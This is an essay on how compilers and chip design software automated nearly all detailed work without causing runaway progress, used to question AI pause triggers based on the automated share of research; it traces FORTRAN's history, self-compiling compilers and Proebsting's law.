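# Compilers and chip design software: near-total automation without runaway progress

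## The claim and what it would mean for a pause

A compiler translates a program written in a high-level language, such as FORTRAN or C, into the machine instructions that a processor runs. To multiply A by B, add C and keep the result, a scientist can write one line of FORTRAN, X = A*B + C. The processor needs roughly four instructions to do this: fetch A, multiply it by B, add C, and store the total in the memory cell that holds X. Before compilers, programmers wrote out every such step themselves and kept track of which cell held what. Almost nobody does so today, outside a few specialised areas.

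Electronic design automation, or EDA, is software that turns a description of what a chip should do into a checked layout that a factory can manufacture. An engineer who wants a circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers writes a line like "sum = a + b". The software picks the logic gates (the basic circuits that make up a chip), about 160 of them in the simplest design. It then places each gate on the silicon, runs wires between them, and checks that signals arrive on time and that the factory can print the pattern. Engineers once drew such layouts by hand.

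Compilers and chip design software took over nearly all of the detailed work in their fields. Programmers and chip designers did not disappear, and computing kept improving at a quick but fairly regular pace. This history has recently come up in arguments about AI, because AI companies have begun to hand the work of developing AI to their own systems. Some people want a rule for when that process has gone far enough to require a pause, and one candidate is to require it once AI does a certain percentage of the research, say 90%. The history of compilers and chip design software is an objection to any rule based on such a percentage.

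### Terms

The automation share of a body of work is the fraction done by machines, measured in hours, lines of code, tasks, or any other unit. A pause trigger is a measured condition that, once met, would require developers to slow or halt AI development.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building more capable successors, which do the same in turn. A research explosion is progress that keeps speeding up because its own results do more and more of the research. Recursive self-improvement can happen without a research explosion, though people often confuse the two. If each generation of models is harder to improve than the one before, AI systems could build all their own successors while progress continued at its old rate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in an August 2026 report that full automation of AI research might do no more than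 keep the current trend going.

In an explosion, the time a field takes to double its output keeps shrinking. A field that doubles its output every two years for half a century is growing very quickly, but it is not exploding, because its doubling time is constant.

### The proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* does not commit the company to pausing alone, but the company expects that it would slow down or stop if other leading developers verifiably did so. Anthropic also writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, and leaves all three open.

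The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked instead for legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The passage appears in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, and is reproduced in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Amodei objects that policy debate treats recursive self-improvement as something that either happens or does not, when it covers a broad spectrum of activities. These range from chores that Anthropic has given its models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to models building their successors with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei wants a principled line between these extremes, and the suggested line is a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days,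 during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The limit therefore depends on the new model's capability and the number of days passed, and the passage does not mention what share of the work is automated.

Yet a share looks like the natural way to mark a place on that spectrum, because it is a single number that a legislator can write into a statute and a journalist can put in a headline. It also rises as people delegate more. Since 100% seems to mean that nobody is left in the process, 90% sounds like an early warning. Anthropic already publishes a share for its code, and IFP cites a forecast by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, that over 99% of AI research and development tasks will be automated by 2032.

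The proposals with thresholds mostly use other units. According to *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's most serious threshold for AI self-improvement requires either a model that does AI research better than the best humans or a fivefold acceleration of progress sustained for several months. The post objects that the speed condition would be met only after roughly three years' worth of progress had already happened, and gives Anthropic's corresponding figure as a doubling. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, uses percentages, but of computing power. Companies might have to use at least 70% of theirs to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results they publish. Auditors inside a company can check this split because the total amount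 of hardware is known, whereas nobody has a comparable total for research.

The closest thing to a share trigger comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress...* (2025), which Davidson presents as a rough research note, sets the danger point at AI that triples the pace of software progress, meaning improvement in AI from better methods rather than more chips. If a company's methods used to halve the computing power needed for a given model every twelve months, tripling the pace would mean halving it every four. Davidson recommends a pause at either of two earlier signs, unless strong protective measures are in place. The first is a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. The second is a result on a test meant to catch a sudden jump that a speed measurement would miss. For example, a company could give an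 AI ten research tasks and treat five completed without help as grounds to pause.

The test's threshold, five tasks out of ten, is a share of a short list that the company itself draws up. Davidson claims that AI which cannot do five of the tasks will not speed up progress much, and that tripling the pace of progress would probably require AI able to automate more than 75% of research tasks. On this argument, a high share is necessary for the dangerous speed-up, so a low share is reassuring, but a high share is not enough to cause alarm. If the test comes out positive and the company still doubts that the model would accelerate anything, Davidson proposes that it pause, give the model to a few employees, and measure the effect on their productivity.

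Legislators have so far treated the share of work done by AI as something to monitor. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a 2026 bill summarized by Rep. Whitesides's office, would let federal evaluators ask developers for their own estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. The summary does not say that any estimate would trigger a pause.

### The argument from the old cases

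Some people who study AI research already compare AI with older tools. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes some observers who see the beginning of an intelligence explosion in AI companies' use of AI, and others who see something as mundane as programming languages replacing machine code. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made a similar point about Anthropic's evidence in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He said that more code written by AI suggests the technology is helpful, and he saw no cause for concern in it.

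1. Compilers came to write nearly all machine instructions, and EDA came to do nearly all of the detailed layout of chips.
2. Measured against the work as people did it before the tools arrived, the automation share in programming and in chip layout therefore came close to 100%.
3. These tools fed back into their own field. Better computers ran better compilers and better design software, which helped people build better computers.
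4. Progress in computing nevertheless did not run away.
5. So a very high automation share, even in a field that improves its own tools, is not sufficient for a research explosion.
6. So a pause trigger set at such a share could fire when no explosion was on the way.

Step 5 is true if the premises are, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of sufficiency, and compilers and chip design software are two. Step 3 matters more than it appears to. Without it, these cases would be no more relevant than the power loom, which automated weaving but not the design of looms.

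A project can be mostly automated without getting much faster. Suppose machines take over 90% of a project, measured in the hours people would have needed, and people still do the other 10% at their usual speed. If the machines finish their part instantly, the project takes a tenth of the time, and no improvement in the machines can make it faster than that. If the machines work no faster than people did, and people have to wait for them, the project finishes no sooner. Automating 90% of the work is therefore compatible with any speed-up between one and ten times. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) makes the general point with an economic model in which AI's effect on a field depends not only on the share of research tasks it performs, but also on how productive it is at those tasks and how strong the bottlenecks are.

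Anthropic accepts this arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, and reports that human code review has itself become a bottleneck. But the company argues that even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, people who spend all their time on the small remaining fraction can each steer far more work, and that this implies compounding acceleration. People would indeed steer more work, but with the automated share fixed at 90% the gain is at most a factor of ten, and it compounds only if the human share keeps shrinking. The limit rises to a hundred at 99% and a thousand at 99.9%. This gives some support to a trigger based on the automated share, since the last few points matter a great deal. It also means that thresholds of 90% and 99%, though numerically close, would mark very different situations.

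People sometimes draw the stronger conclusion from the same history that the automation share is not a well-defined quantity. On this view, "AI does 90% of the research" sounds like a measurement, but nothing determines what the 90% is a percentage of.

An automation share is calculated from a list of the tasks that make up the work, each with a weight, by adding up the weights of the tasks that machines do. The weighted list is called the basket, and the same automation can produce very different shares depending on which basket is used. Imagine a programmer in the early 1950s whose job takes 100 hours: 10 to work out the method, 70 to write the machine instructions and 20 to find the mistakes. A compiler then takes over writing the instructions. The automation share is 70% if the basket is the hours of the old job, and 100% if it is the machine instructions written. Now suppose the programmer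 spends the 70 free hours on new programs, still working out methods and finding mistakes. A basket based on a survey of what programmers now do all day would give a share of zero, because nobody lists the compiler's tasks as work any more.

The same is true of current figures. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and its leaders' estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Neither figure includes the machine instructions that compilers produce from this code. A programmer in 1950 would have considered those instructions to be the code.

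In *Six milestones for AI automation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, gives a different reason to doubt that the contributions of people and machines are shares of a whole. Her example is farming. Without machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. Without people, they would fall by 100%, since tractors do not farm on their own. The two losses need not add up to 100%, because people and machines make each other more productive. Farming therefore looks more than 90% automated if measured by the loss of machines, but not automated at all if measured by the loss of people. Similarly, programmers would get very little done without compilers, and compilers would produce nothing without programmers.

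This also makes the meaning of 100% less obvious than it seems. Cotra defines full automation of AI research as the point at which the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, a figure Cotra calls pretty arbitrary. The definition is clear and doesn't require a basket of tasks, but no company is likely to test it by firing its staff.

If only the weaker conclusion holds, the share is well defined but not sufficient, and a regulator can keep it and add what is missing, such as a measurement of speed or of bottlenecks. The worst outcome the old cases then suggest is a false alarm, a costly pause that nobody needed. If the stronger conclusion holds, the share is ill-defined, and adding measurements does not repair it. Someone has to settle the basket first, perhaps by fixing it at one date and using it unchanged afterwards (a "frozen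 basket"). Davidson's ten tasks would be a frozen basket if the company kept them, but Davidson expects harder tests to replace them as AI comes close to passing. Without an agreed basket, there is also a risk of a missed alarm. A company could base the share on the work its staff still do, which changes as AI takes over the old tasks, and report a modest share every year while its research kept accelerating.

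The two conclusions are also in tension. The argument for insufficiency needs step 2, the claim that the automation share in programming and chip layout came close to 100%. Anyone who holds that automation shares have no definite value cannot make that claim, and so loses the counterexample. They could avoid this by specifying the basket of tasks, the work as people did it before the tools, and claiming only that the share was high on that basket. But then a trigger could specify its basket too, and the objection to it would have to be that a regulator could learn too little from the number about what happens next, even though the number is definite.

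## 1952 to 1960: compilers take over the writing of machine code

Until the mid-1950s, people wrote almost all programs in machine language, the numeric codes that a processor executes directly, or in assembly language, which gives each code a short name but still takes one line per instruction. To add up a list of numbers, a programmer had to choose the instructions and memory cells and make the "add" instruction refer to a new cell on each pass through the loop.

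Some machines made that last job easier by providing index registers, which are small stores inside the processor. The number in an index register shifts the address in an instruction, so that one instruction can work its way along a list. The IBM 704, a large scientific computer that IBM announced in 1954, had three index registers, while earlier machines often had none. If a calculation on the 704 had to keep its place in five lists, the programmer decided which three places to hold in registers at each moment and wrote extra instructions to save and reload the others. John Backus, who led IBM's FORTRAN project, described the work in a 1978 talk (Backus, in *Transcript of Presentation*) as a "black art" in which each programmer had private tricks for cramming programs into tiny memories.

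Programmers then looked for errors in their code on the computer itself. According to Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, debugging took up a quarter to a half of a computer's time, and the programmers at a computing centre cost at least as much as the machine. Programming and debugging therefore made up as much as three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer. Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) estimated in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, which introduced the finished compiler, that preparing a scientific problem accounted for about two-thirds of the cost of solving it and more than 90% of the elapsed time.

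Before the tools were in general use, two well-informed groups disagreed widely about how much of that preparation a machine could take over. Grace Hopper, who directed programming research at the makers of the UNIVAC computer, divided the work among three people in a 1955 talk. An analyst chose the mathematical method, a programmer adapted it to the particular computer and drew detailed flow charts, and a coder turned the charts into instructions. Hopper (1955), in *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, put analysis, programming and problem definition at 85% of preparation time, and coding and debugging at 15%. The FORTRAN group thought that the general plan was often a small job compared with devising and coding the machine procedures. Part of the difference may come from the flow charts, which Hopper counted as programming and the FORTRAN group probably counted among the machine procedures.

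### A-0 and "automatic programming"

Hopper's first compiler, A-0, ran on the UNIVAC in May 1952. In a paper from the same month, *The Education of a Computer*, Hopper (1952) explained the method. It relied on a library of subroutines, which are tested pieces of machine code that each do one thing, such as computing a sine.

To compute e^(−x²) sin(cx), a mathematician first broke the formula into steps: square x, raise e to minus that number, multiply x by c, take the sine, and multiply the exponential by the sine. Each step went on its own line, with a short code for the subroutine (such as "amc" for multiplication by a constant) and numbers that identified the inputs and the result. The compiling routine looked up each subroutine in the library, copied it into the new program and changed its addresses to suit its new position. It also added the instructions that carried results from one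 subroutine to the next.

A-0 did less than a modern compiler does, because the mathematician still had to break down the formula. *Grace Hopper*, a post on the blog Shape of Code, notes that what A-0's makers called compiling sounds like the job of a modern assembler, a much simpler program that turns assembly language into numeric codes. Hopper nevertheless wrote that "the compiling routine is the programmer" and expected a well-stocked library to cut programming from weeks to hours.

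People called this kind of work automatic programming, which was a broad term. Backus recalled that to many programmers in 1954 it meant only that the computer accepted short names for instructions and memory cells. The most popular systems made an awkward computer behave like a more convenient one by interpreting each instruction of an invented code while the program ran. Most of the larger systems slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten, including an elegant one at MIT by J. H. Laning and N. Zierler. Their system already accepted ordinary algebraic formulas in 1953, and Backus considered it the world's first working algebraic compiler. Programmers concluded from these systems that a machine could not write efficient programs.

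### The FORTRAN project

In late 1953, Backus wrote to his manager proposing a practical system for the 704, and IBM agreed. The 704 made the task harder. On older machines, programs spent most of their time in slow subroutines for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers like 1.5 × 10²⁰), so nobody noticed inefficient code elsewhere. The 704 did this arithmetic in its circuits, about ten times faster, which Backus said exposed those inefficiencies.

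The group believed that users might well reject FORTRAN if its first programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones. It therefore treated the language as the easy part and concentrated on making the compiler produce fast machine code. In late 1954 and early 1955, Backus and two colleagues told prospective customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months. The estimate stayed at six months until IBM distributed the system in April 1957. By then the project had taken some 18 person-years.

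### How a compiler translates a formula in a loop

Suppose a table A has 20 rows, one for each customer, and 10 columns, one for each product, and records how many units of each product each customer bought. A list W holds the ten prices. The third customer's bill is the sum, over all ten products, of price times quantity. After a line that reserves memory for A and W, the FORTRAN program is:

```
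      S = 0.0
      DO 5 J = 1, 10
    5 S = S + W(J)*A(3,J)
```

The DO line makes the computer carry out every statement down through the one numbered 5, first with J equal to 1, then 2, and so on up to 10.

The compiler first parses the statements, working out their structure. It recognises the second line as a loop and the third as an arithmetic formula whose result goes into S. It treats J as a whole number, because FORTRAN reserved names beginning with I to N for whole numbers.

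Next it settles the order of the operations. The formula begins with S plus something, but by the usual convention multiplication comes before addition. The FORTRAN compiler made this order explicit by giving each operation a level and rewriting the formula as a chain of small definitions:

- u0 = S + u1
- u1 = W(J) × A(3,J)

Reading the definitions from the bottom up gives a correct order of calculation. A mechanical translation would store u1 in memory and fetch it back for the addition. The compiler omitted both steps because the 704 left the product in the accumulator, the register where it also did additions.

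The compiler then has to find A(3,J) in memory, which is one long row of cells. FORTRAN stored tables column by column. Since each column here has 20 entries, the third customer's purchases lie 20 cells apart. Like a good hand coder, the FORTRAN compiler found each cell by adding 20 to the previous position, which avoided a multiplication by 20 on every pass. This was safe because the DO statement guarantees that J goes up in equal steps. The position in W goes up by one cell at a time.

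To assign registers, the compiler first assumed that the machine had as many index registers as it needed, one for each pattern of subscripts (the numbers or letters in brackets). The example needs two, for (J) and (3,J), and the 704 had three. Larger programs needed more. One example in the 1957 paper, which multiplies a table by a copy of itself with rows and columns swapped, has four patterns: (I,K), (J,K), (I,J) and (J,I). Such programs had to save and reload registers as they ran, and this took more time in the parts that ran often. So the compiler simulated the flow of the program, using random numbers to decide which way each branch went, and counted how often each stretch ran. It then assigned registers in the busiest stretches first. When all three were full, it searched ahead in the program for the one it could replace with the least delay. As a result, registers were saved and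 reloaded mostly in stretches that seldom ran.

Finally the compiler puts out the instructions. Somewhat simplified, those for the loop are:

1. Set index register 1 to the start of W.
2. Set index register 2 to the start of the third row of A.
3. Load the price that register 1 points to.
4. Multiply it by the quantity that register 2 points to.
5. Add S.
6. Store the total in S.
7. Add 20 to index register 2.
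8. Add 1 to index register 1.
9. If index register 1 has not passed 10, go back to instruction 3.

The compiler has turned two lines of FORTRAN into nine instructions, and the line that sets S to zero adds about two more. The last part of the compiler turns all of them into binary code with definite addresses.

In real programs the compiler rearranged much more than this. Backus remembered that the group would study output they were sure was wrong and find that it was correct. The compiler sometimes reorganised a large part of a program to save one instruction. Some of this effort was wasted. *FORTRAN* (Backus and Heising, 1964) describes a large early program that took 20 minutes to compile. The compiler spent ten of those minutes analysing index registers, although the program did not use any.

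### What the programmer still decided

In the example, a person decided to compute a bill, chose the method, laid out the table with customers in rows, and made sure the prices in W were in the same order as the columns of A. If the prices had been in the wrong order, the compiler would still have translated the program correctly, but the bill would have been wrong. The compiler could report a missing comma or bracket, at first in cryptic messages, but it could not check whether a formula was the one the programmer needed.

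Programmers also kept some influence over speed. The compiler optimised loops written with DO statements and gave much less attention to loops built out of jumps. Programmers could also estimate how often the program would take each branch, and the compiler used these estimates to guide the simulation. Hopper had warned in the 1955 talk that routines of this kind could neither define a problem nor adapt it to a computer, and "only eliminate the clerical part of the job".

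### How good the compiled programs were

The FORTRAN group had hoped to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of its former amount. As evidence, Backus and colleagues described a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The 704 compiled them in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong, but the programmer traced the error to one statement, rewrote it, recompiled, and got a correct program. The programmer estimated that hand coding would have taken about three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and that the resulting program would not have run appreciably faster. Backus and colleagues conceded that a single job is seldom a good measure of a system, particularly when the system's authors choose it.

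In the first set of programs, each FORTRAN statement produced about 4 to 20 machine instructions. Coding took about a quarter to a twentieth as long as in assembly language, though the group said this saving was hard to estimate. A year and a half later, *Automatic Programming* (Backus, 1958) gave an average of seven instructions per statement. The Service Bureau Corporation, which did contract programming, had kept careful records of both FORTRAN and assembly-language jobs and found that a finished, debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN.

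The group had worried most about whether compiled programs would match hand-written ones, and Backus reported that users found them about as fast and about the same length. Neither paper has a table comparing the running times of compiled and hand-written programs for the same problem, so the claim rests on users' impressions and the judgement of the people who built the compiler. It is still believable, because Backus and Heising wrote in 1964 that compiled programs usually compared well with hand-coded ones if people wrote their loops with DO statements, and because installations that paid for every minute of machine time kept using FORTRAN.

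One such installation was General Motors Research, whose account comes from outside IBM. Its speaker at the 1978 conference where Backus gave his talk (Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*) said FORTRAN cut programming and coding effort by a factor of 5 to 10, not counting the time spent formulating and analysing the problem. The total cost of a typical programming assignment, including computer time, fell by a factor of only 2.5.

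Most of the difference comes from work that FORTRAN did not speed up, which is another case of Amdahl's law. The same limit appears in Backus's 1958 figures, which put programming and debugging at a half to three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem in assembly language. If that part falls to a quarter of its former cost and the rest stays the same, the total falls by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3. Ryckman added that even these savings soon lost much of their meaning, because people started to write larger and more complex programs, which made direct comparison impossible.

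### The usage figures of 1958

The 1958 paper also contains what is probably the earliest figure for the share of programming that was automated. It gives two separate counts, which later accounts often merge.

The first comes from an April 1958 survey of 26 installations, meaning computing centres with a 704. Over half of them used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. Many, especially the newer ones, used it for 80% or more of their work, and almost all used it for some. These results count installations, and measure each one's use by problems or by "work", so they do not give an overall share. The headline result would hold if 14 centres used FORTRAN for just over half of their problems and 12 hardly used it. If all 26 had equally many problems, the overall share would then be about 27%. The true figure is higher because some centres were at 80% or more, but Backus does not say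 how many.

For the second count, Backus cites "recent reports of usage" from about 60 installations, with 66 machines, equipped to use FORTRAN. More than half of the machine instructions for these machines were "being produced by FORTRAN". Backus is more cautious in the paper's summary, where he says that people thought this was the case. The figure is a share of all the instructions that programmers and the compiler were producing for these machines, not of running time, so a short program that ran all night counted for less than a long one that ran once.

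Backus does not explain how the installations counted. The first version of FORTRAN retranslated the whole program after each correction, so an installation that counted all the compiler's output would have counted many instructions more than once. If the installations counted only finished programs, the figure is a fair measure of how much hand coding the compiler replaced, because compiled and hand-written programs were about equally long.

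In a recent essay, *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, Haldar writes that a 1958 survey found that FORTRAN had produced over half of all code running on IBM computers. This claim combines the survey from the first count with the instructions from the second, and extends the result to all of IBM's machines, though Backus's figures cover only the 704. About 265 centres with a smaller IBM computer, the 650, had asked for a version of FORTRAN, and Backus wrote that nobody knew how much they used it.

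General Motors used a different measure, FORTRAN's share of the load on its 704. That share was 40% by the end of 1957, eight months after the compiler arrived, and reached almost 100% in later years. All of these figures show FORTRAN spreading rapidly, but they can't be plotted on a single graph because they measure different things. A later section covers what they would have been with other denominators.

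### What people expected to follow

Much of the early resistance was about efficiency. Programmers regarded their work as a creative art, and Backus thought they were right to. They had also heard too many glowing descriptions of systems that turned out to be slow and full of odd restrictions. When the FORTRAN group toured the country to describe its plans, most listeners did not believe that the compiled programs would be efficient. The chairman who introduced Backus in 1978 admitted that he was still "steadfastly resisting" in 1959. At the same session, Backus said that mainly economics had won the sceptics over (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

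According to Haldar, Hopper's managers and colleagues thought automatic programming was crazy and feared that it would make programmers obsolete. The FORTRAN group did make a large claim, writing in its preliminary report of November 1954 that the system "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called the group's view of debugging hopelessly optimistic, and said that the first release was poor at catching even syntax errors.

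Hopper's forecasts were more specific. In 1952 she expected that the programmer "may return to being a mathematician", since a machine would do the dull part. In 1955 she wrote that automatic coding might someday replace the coder "or release him to become a programmer". She described telling a computer to write the payroll checks, and pushing a button, as part of the "science-fiction future". She was nearly right about the coder, because a compiler could do the separate job of turning flow charts into instructions.

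The word "programmer" survived, however, and came to cover people whom Hopper would have called coders. When asked in 1978 why "programmer" had replaced "coder", Backus said it was for the same reason that janitors had become custodians. Anyone who measured the effect of compilers by counting programmers would therefore have missed the disappearance of the coder.

At the end of his 1958 paper, Backus wrote that he thought writing an efficient program for a complex task was a kind of thinking, so progress in getting machines to think would improve compilers. He also expected compilers to help people build thinking machines, because that research needed programs too long and complicated to write by hand. His example was an IBM program for proving geometry theorems, which the company expected to reach about 16,000 machine instructions, all compiled from a few thousand FORTRAN statements. Some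 of the people writing such programs felt that the task would have been virtually impossible if they had also had to deal with machine code.

Backus expected each field to speed up the other, which is close to the idea of recursive self-improvement, but he assumed that people would do the research and did not say how fast the process would go. He also did not discuss a shorter loop, in which a compiler translates its own next version. Corrado Böhm in Italy had already published a compiler written in its own language, and compiler writers widely adopted that method in the following decades.

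## 1960 to 2000: compilers compile themselves, and programming keeps growing

A self-hosting compiler is written in the language it translates. Its source code must be compiled before a processor can run it, and an older version of the same compiler can do this. Only the first version needs a different tool to translate it, and its makers can write that version in assembly language or in another language that already has a compiler.

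Before 2000, a compiler that compiles itself was the nearest thing in computing to a program that improves itself. When people found a way to make compiled programs faster, they could add it to their compiler and then run the new compiler on its own source code, which made the compiler faster too.

### The three-stage build

The GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), a free and widely used set of compilers for C and other languages, normally compiles itself. According to *Makefile Targets*, a page of GCC's technical documentation, the standard procedure compiles GCC three times, first with whatever compiler the machine already has and then twice with the version just built.

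Suppose programmers write a new optimiser, the part of a compiler that rearranges instructions to save time, and it makes compiled programs run twice as fast.

1. The old compiler translates the new source code in 10 minutes. The result, stage 1, contains the new optimiser, so it produces fast programs. But it runs slowly itself, because the old compiler produced its instructions.
2. Stage 1 translates the same source code. This takes 12 minutes, since stage 1 runs slowly and has extra optimising to do. The result, stage 2, not only contains the new optimiser but has also passed through it, so it runs twice as fast as stage 1.
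3. Stage 2 translates the same source code in 6 minutes. The result, stage 3, is identical to stage 2.

Stage 3 would also need 6 minutes for this job, and so would any later stage. The speed doubles once and then stays the same. If it doubled in every round, stage 11 would run 1,024 times as fast as stage 1.

Stages 2 and 3 match because the compilers that produced them, stages 1 and 2, are translations of the same source code. Stages 1 and 2 therefore apply the same rules to the same input and differ only in speed.

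GCC's developers use this as a test. The build compares stages 2 and 3, and GCC's installation guide warns that a difference normally means stage 2 has compiled GCC incorrectly, a potentially serious bug. According to *Building GCC*, an OSDev Wiki tutorial for people who write operating systems, the third build is only for this check. A compiler that kept changing itself in the third round would therefore fail the test.

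### Why the gain stops

Running a compiler does not change the optimisations written in its source code. Many of these are small rules that someone had to notice and write down. *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (Lopes and Regehr, 2018) gives an example from the Go compiler. The operation XOR flips the bits of one number wherever another number has a 1. Flipping the same bits twice restores the original, so the compiler can replace "x XOR (x XOR y)" with y and save two operations. LLVM, another large free compiler, had 30,000 lines of code for simplifications of this general kind. Making a compiler run twice as fast lets it apply its rules in half the time, but does not give it any new ones.

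Faster compilers help the people who write compilers, because they wait less when they test an idea. This creates a feedback loop, but the people in it think no faster than before. Whether such a loop sustains itself depends on how much each improvement helps people find the next, a condition that a later section states exactly.

GCC's developers can get a little more out of the procedure by building a version with counters that record which instructions and branches run most often. They use this version to compile GCC, then rebuild GCC using the counts. (The first FORTRAN compiler estimated similar frequencies by simulation.) In experiments with version 3.3, this made GCC about 7% faster at compiling C programs. Repeating it should add little, since the same source code doing the same job would give nearly the same counts.

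Some programs do look for new optimisations. A 1979 program by Christopher Fraser simulated pairs of neighbouring instructions and, where it could, replaced each pair with a single equivalent instruction. Later programs of this type, called superoptimizers, search for the most efficient way to do what a short piece of code does. Lopes and Regehr proposed a loop in which a search tool finds code that the compiler handles badly, a theorem prover checks that a faster version gives the same results, and the new rule goes into the compiler. That would come much closer to self-improvement than a three-stage build does. But in 2018 it was still a research programme, and Lopes and Regehr wrote that much work remained. AI agents can now write whole compilers, but nothing comparable existed before 2000.

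### Proebsting's estimate

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed, partly as a joke, that compiler improvements double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. He was playing on the popular form of Moore's law, in which computing power doubles every 18 months.

*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) describes a method for estimating how quickly compiler optimisation speeds up programs. The method compares the running times of some typical programs with the compiler's optimiser switched on and off. The ratio of the two times is the total speedup from optimisation. Proebsting assumed a ratio of about 4 and about 36 years of research. That is two doublings, one every 18 years, or about 4% a year. Scott notes that Proebsting chose the 4 and the 36 to arrive at 18. Hardware was improving by about 60% a year at the time.

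Scott then measured the ratio, using a standard set of test programs on a workstation of the late 1990s. Optimisation made the eight programs that mainly work with whole numbers 3.3 times as fast on average. It made the nine scientific programs, which mainly do floating-point arithmetic, 8.1 times as fast on average, with a range of 3.5 to 17.3. Scott calculated that over the 45 years since 1955, this is 2.8% a year for the whole-number programs and 4.9% for the scientific ones. At 2.8%, speed doubles about every 25 years.

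The method's weak point is its baseline. Lopes and Regehr reject the method because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning, a problem Scott had also seen. Even with its optimiser off, the workstation's compiler made simple improvements that the earliest compilers may not have made, so the measured ratio probably understates what compiler research achieved. The calculation also spreads the gain evenly over 45 years, but the FORTRAN compiler of 1957 was already good at loops and index registers. If much of the gain came that early, later progress was slower than the averages suggest.

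A cleaner test keeps the program and the computer the same and changes only the version of the compiler. Several people have tried this, all of them with compilers from after 2000:

- In *Collective Mind, Part II* (2015), researchers compiled a neural-network program with versions of GCC from 2006 and 2014. The newer version made it 4% faster, or about half a percent a year. Trying at least 100 combinations of settings on the 2006 version gave 27%, so a search through existing options gained more than eight years of new releases.
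- A blog post with the same title as Scott's paper, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compares versions of LLVM from 2010 and 2020 on a library that processes 3D shapes. Most of the code ran 10 to 20% faster, and some ran slightly slower. The blogger suggested changing the 18 years to 50, but also pointed out that people had tuned this library by hand, which may have left less for a compiler to do.
- In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025), researchers compared GCC 5 with GCC 14, which came nine years later. The running time of one artificially generated program fell by about 27% at a high optimisation setting. That is about 3.6% a year, close to Proebsting's figure.
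- ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers*, a 2026 article, reports gains of 1.5 to 7.9% between two recent versions of LLVM, depending on the computer and the type of program. On the whole-number tests, nearly all of the gain came from two programs. One of them, which computes on encrypted data, more than doubled in speed on one machine.

These tests are small and cover different programs, so they can't show whether progress is slowing down. The measured gains were usually between half a percent and a few percent a year, with no sign of acceleration. Lopes and Regehr thought even 4% was probably too high.

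The newer compilers also took longer to run. Compiling with optimisation took about twice as long with the 2020 version of LLVM as with the 2010 version, and about 42% longer with GCC 14 than with GCC 5. In the three-stage example, the new compiler took 6 minutes instead of the old one's 10 because I assumed that the extra optimising took little time. In practice, compiler writers have accepted slower compilers in return for faster programs, which weakens the feedback loop further.

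The speed of compiled programs is a narrow measure of what compilers contributed, however. Scott cites Bill Pugh, another compiler researcher, as saying that optimisation is particularly valuable when it lets programmers use the convenient features of a high-level language without making their programs slower. Proebsting similarly suggested that researchers should concentrate on making programmers more productive.

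### Brooks's nine-tenths

The well-known essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986), by Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, considered how much more productive programmers could become. It divided the making of software into essential and accidental tasks. The essential work is designing the program as a set of ideas: what data it keeps, what it does with them, and how its parts fit together. The accidental work, some of which compilers do, is expressing that design in a programming language and fitting it to a machine with limited memory and speed.

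Amdahl's law applies here too, with human effort in place of elapsed time. If accidental tasks take up a fraction *a* of the total effort, a tool that removes all of them lets people produce 1/(1 − *a*) times as much as before. Brooks concluded that removing all accidental work would not bring a tenfold gain unless it made up more than nine-tenths of what software engineers did. He predicted that no single development would bring such a gain within a decade.

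The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate how much work high-level languages removed. Brooks wrote that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. If that gain came only from removing translation work, translation must have been at least 80% of the effort. General Motors reported that the total cost of a programming assignment fell by a factor of 2.5, which implies that the work FORTRAN removed had made up at least 60% of the cost. If coding and debugging made up 15% of preparation time, as Hopper estimated, removing them entirely would have raised productivity only about 1.2 times. Either the gains were smaller than people remembered, or Hopper's division did not fit the work FORTRAN users were doing.

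Brooks also argued that the biggest gain from high-level languages came from the first move away from machine code. If a job has 10 hours of essential work and 90 hours of accidental work, a high-level language that removes 80 of the accidental hours cuts the job from 100 hours to 20, a fivefold gain. A perfect successor could remove only the remaining 10 accidental hours, which would at most double the programmer's output. Brooks therefore did not expect much from Ada, a heavily publicised new language of the 1980s.

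The argument depends on the size of the accidental share, which Brooks judged from experience and did not measure. Elsewhere, for example, he asks whether the kind of notation that object-oriented languages eliminate could be nine-tenths of the work, and answers only "I doubt it".

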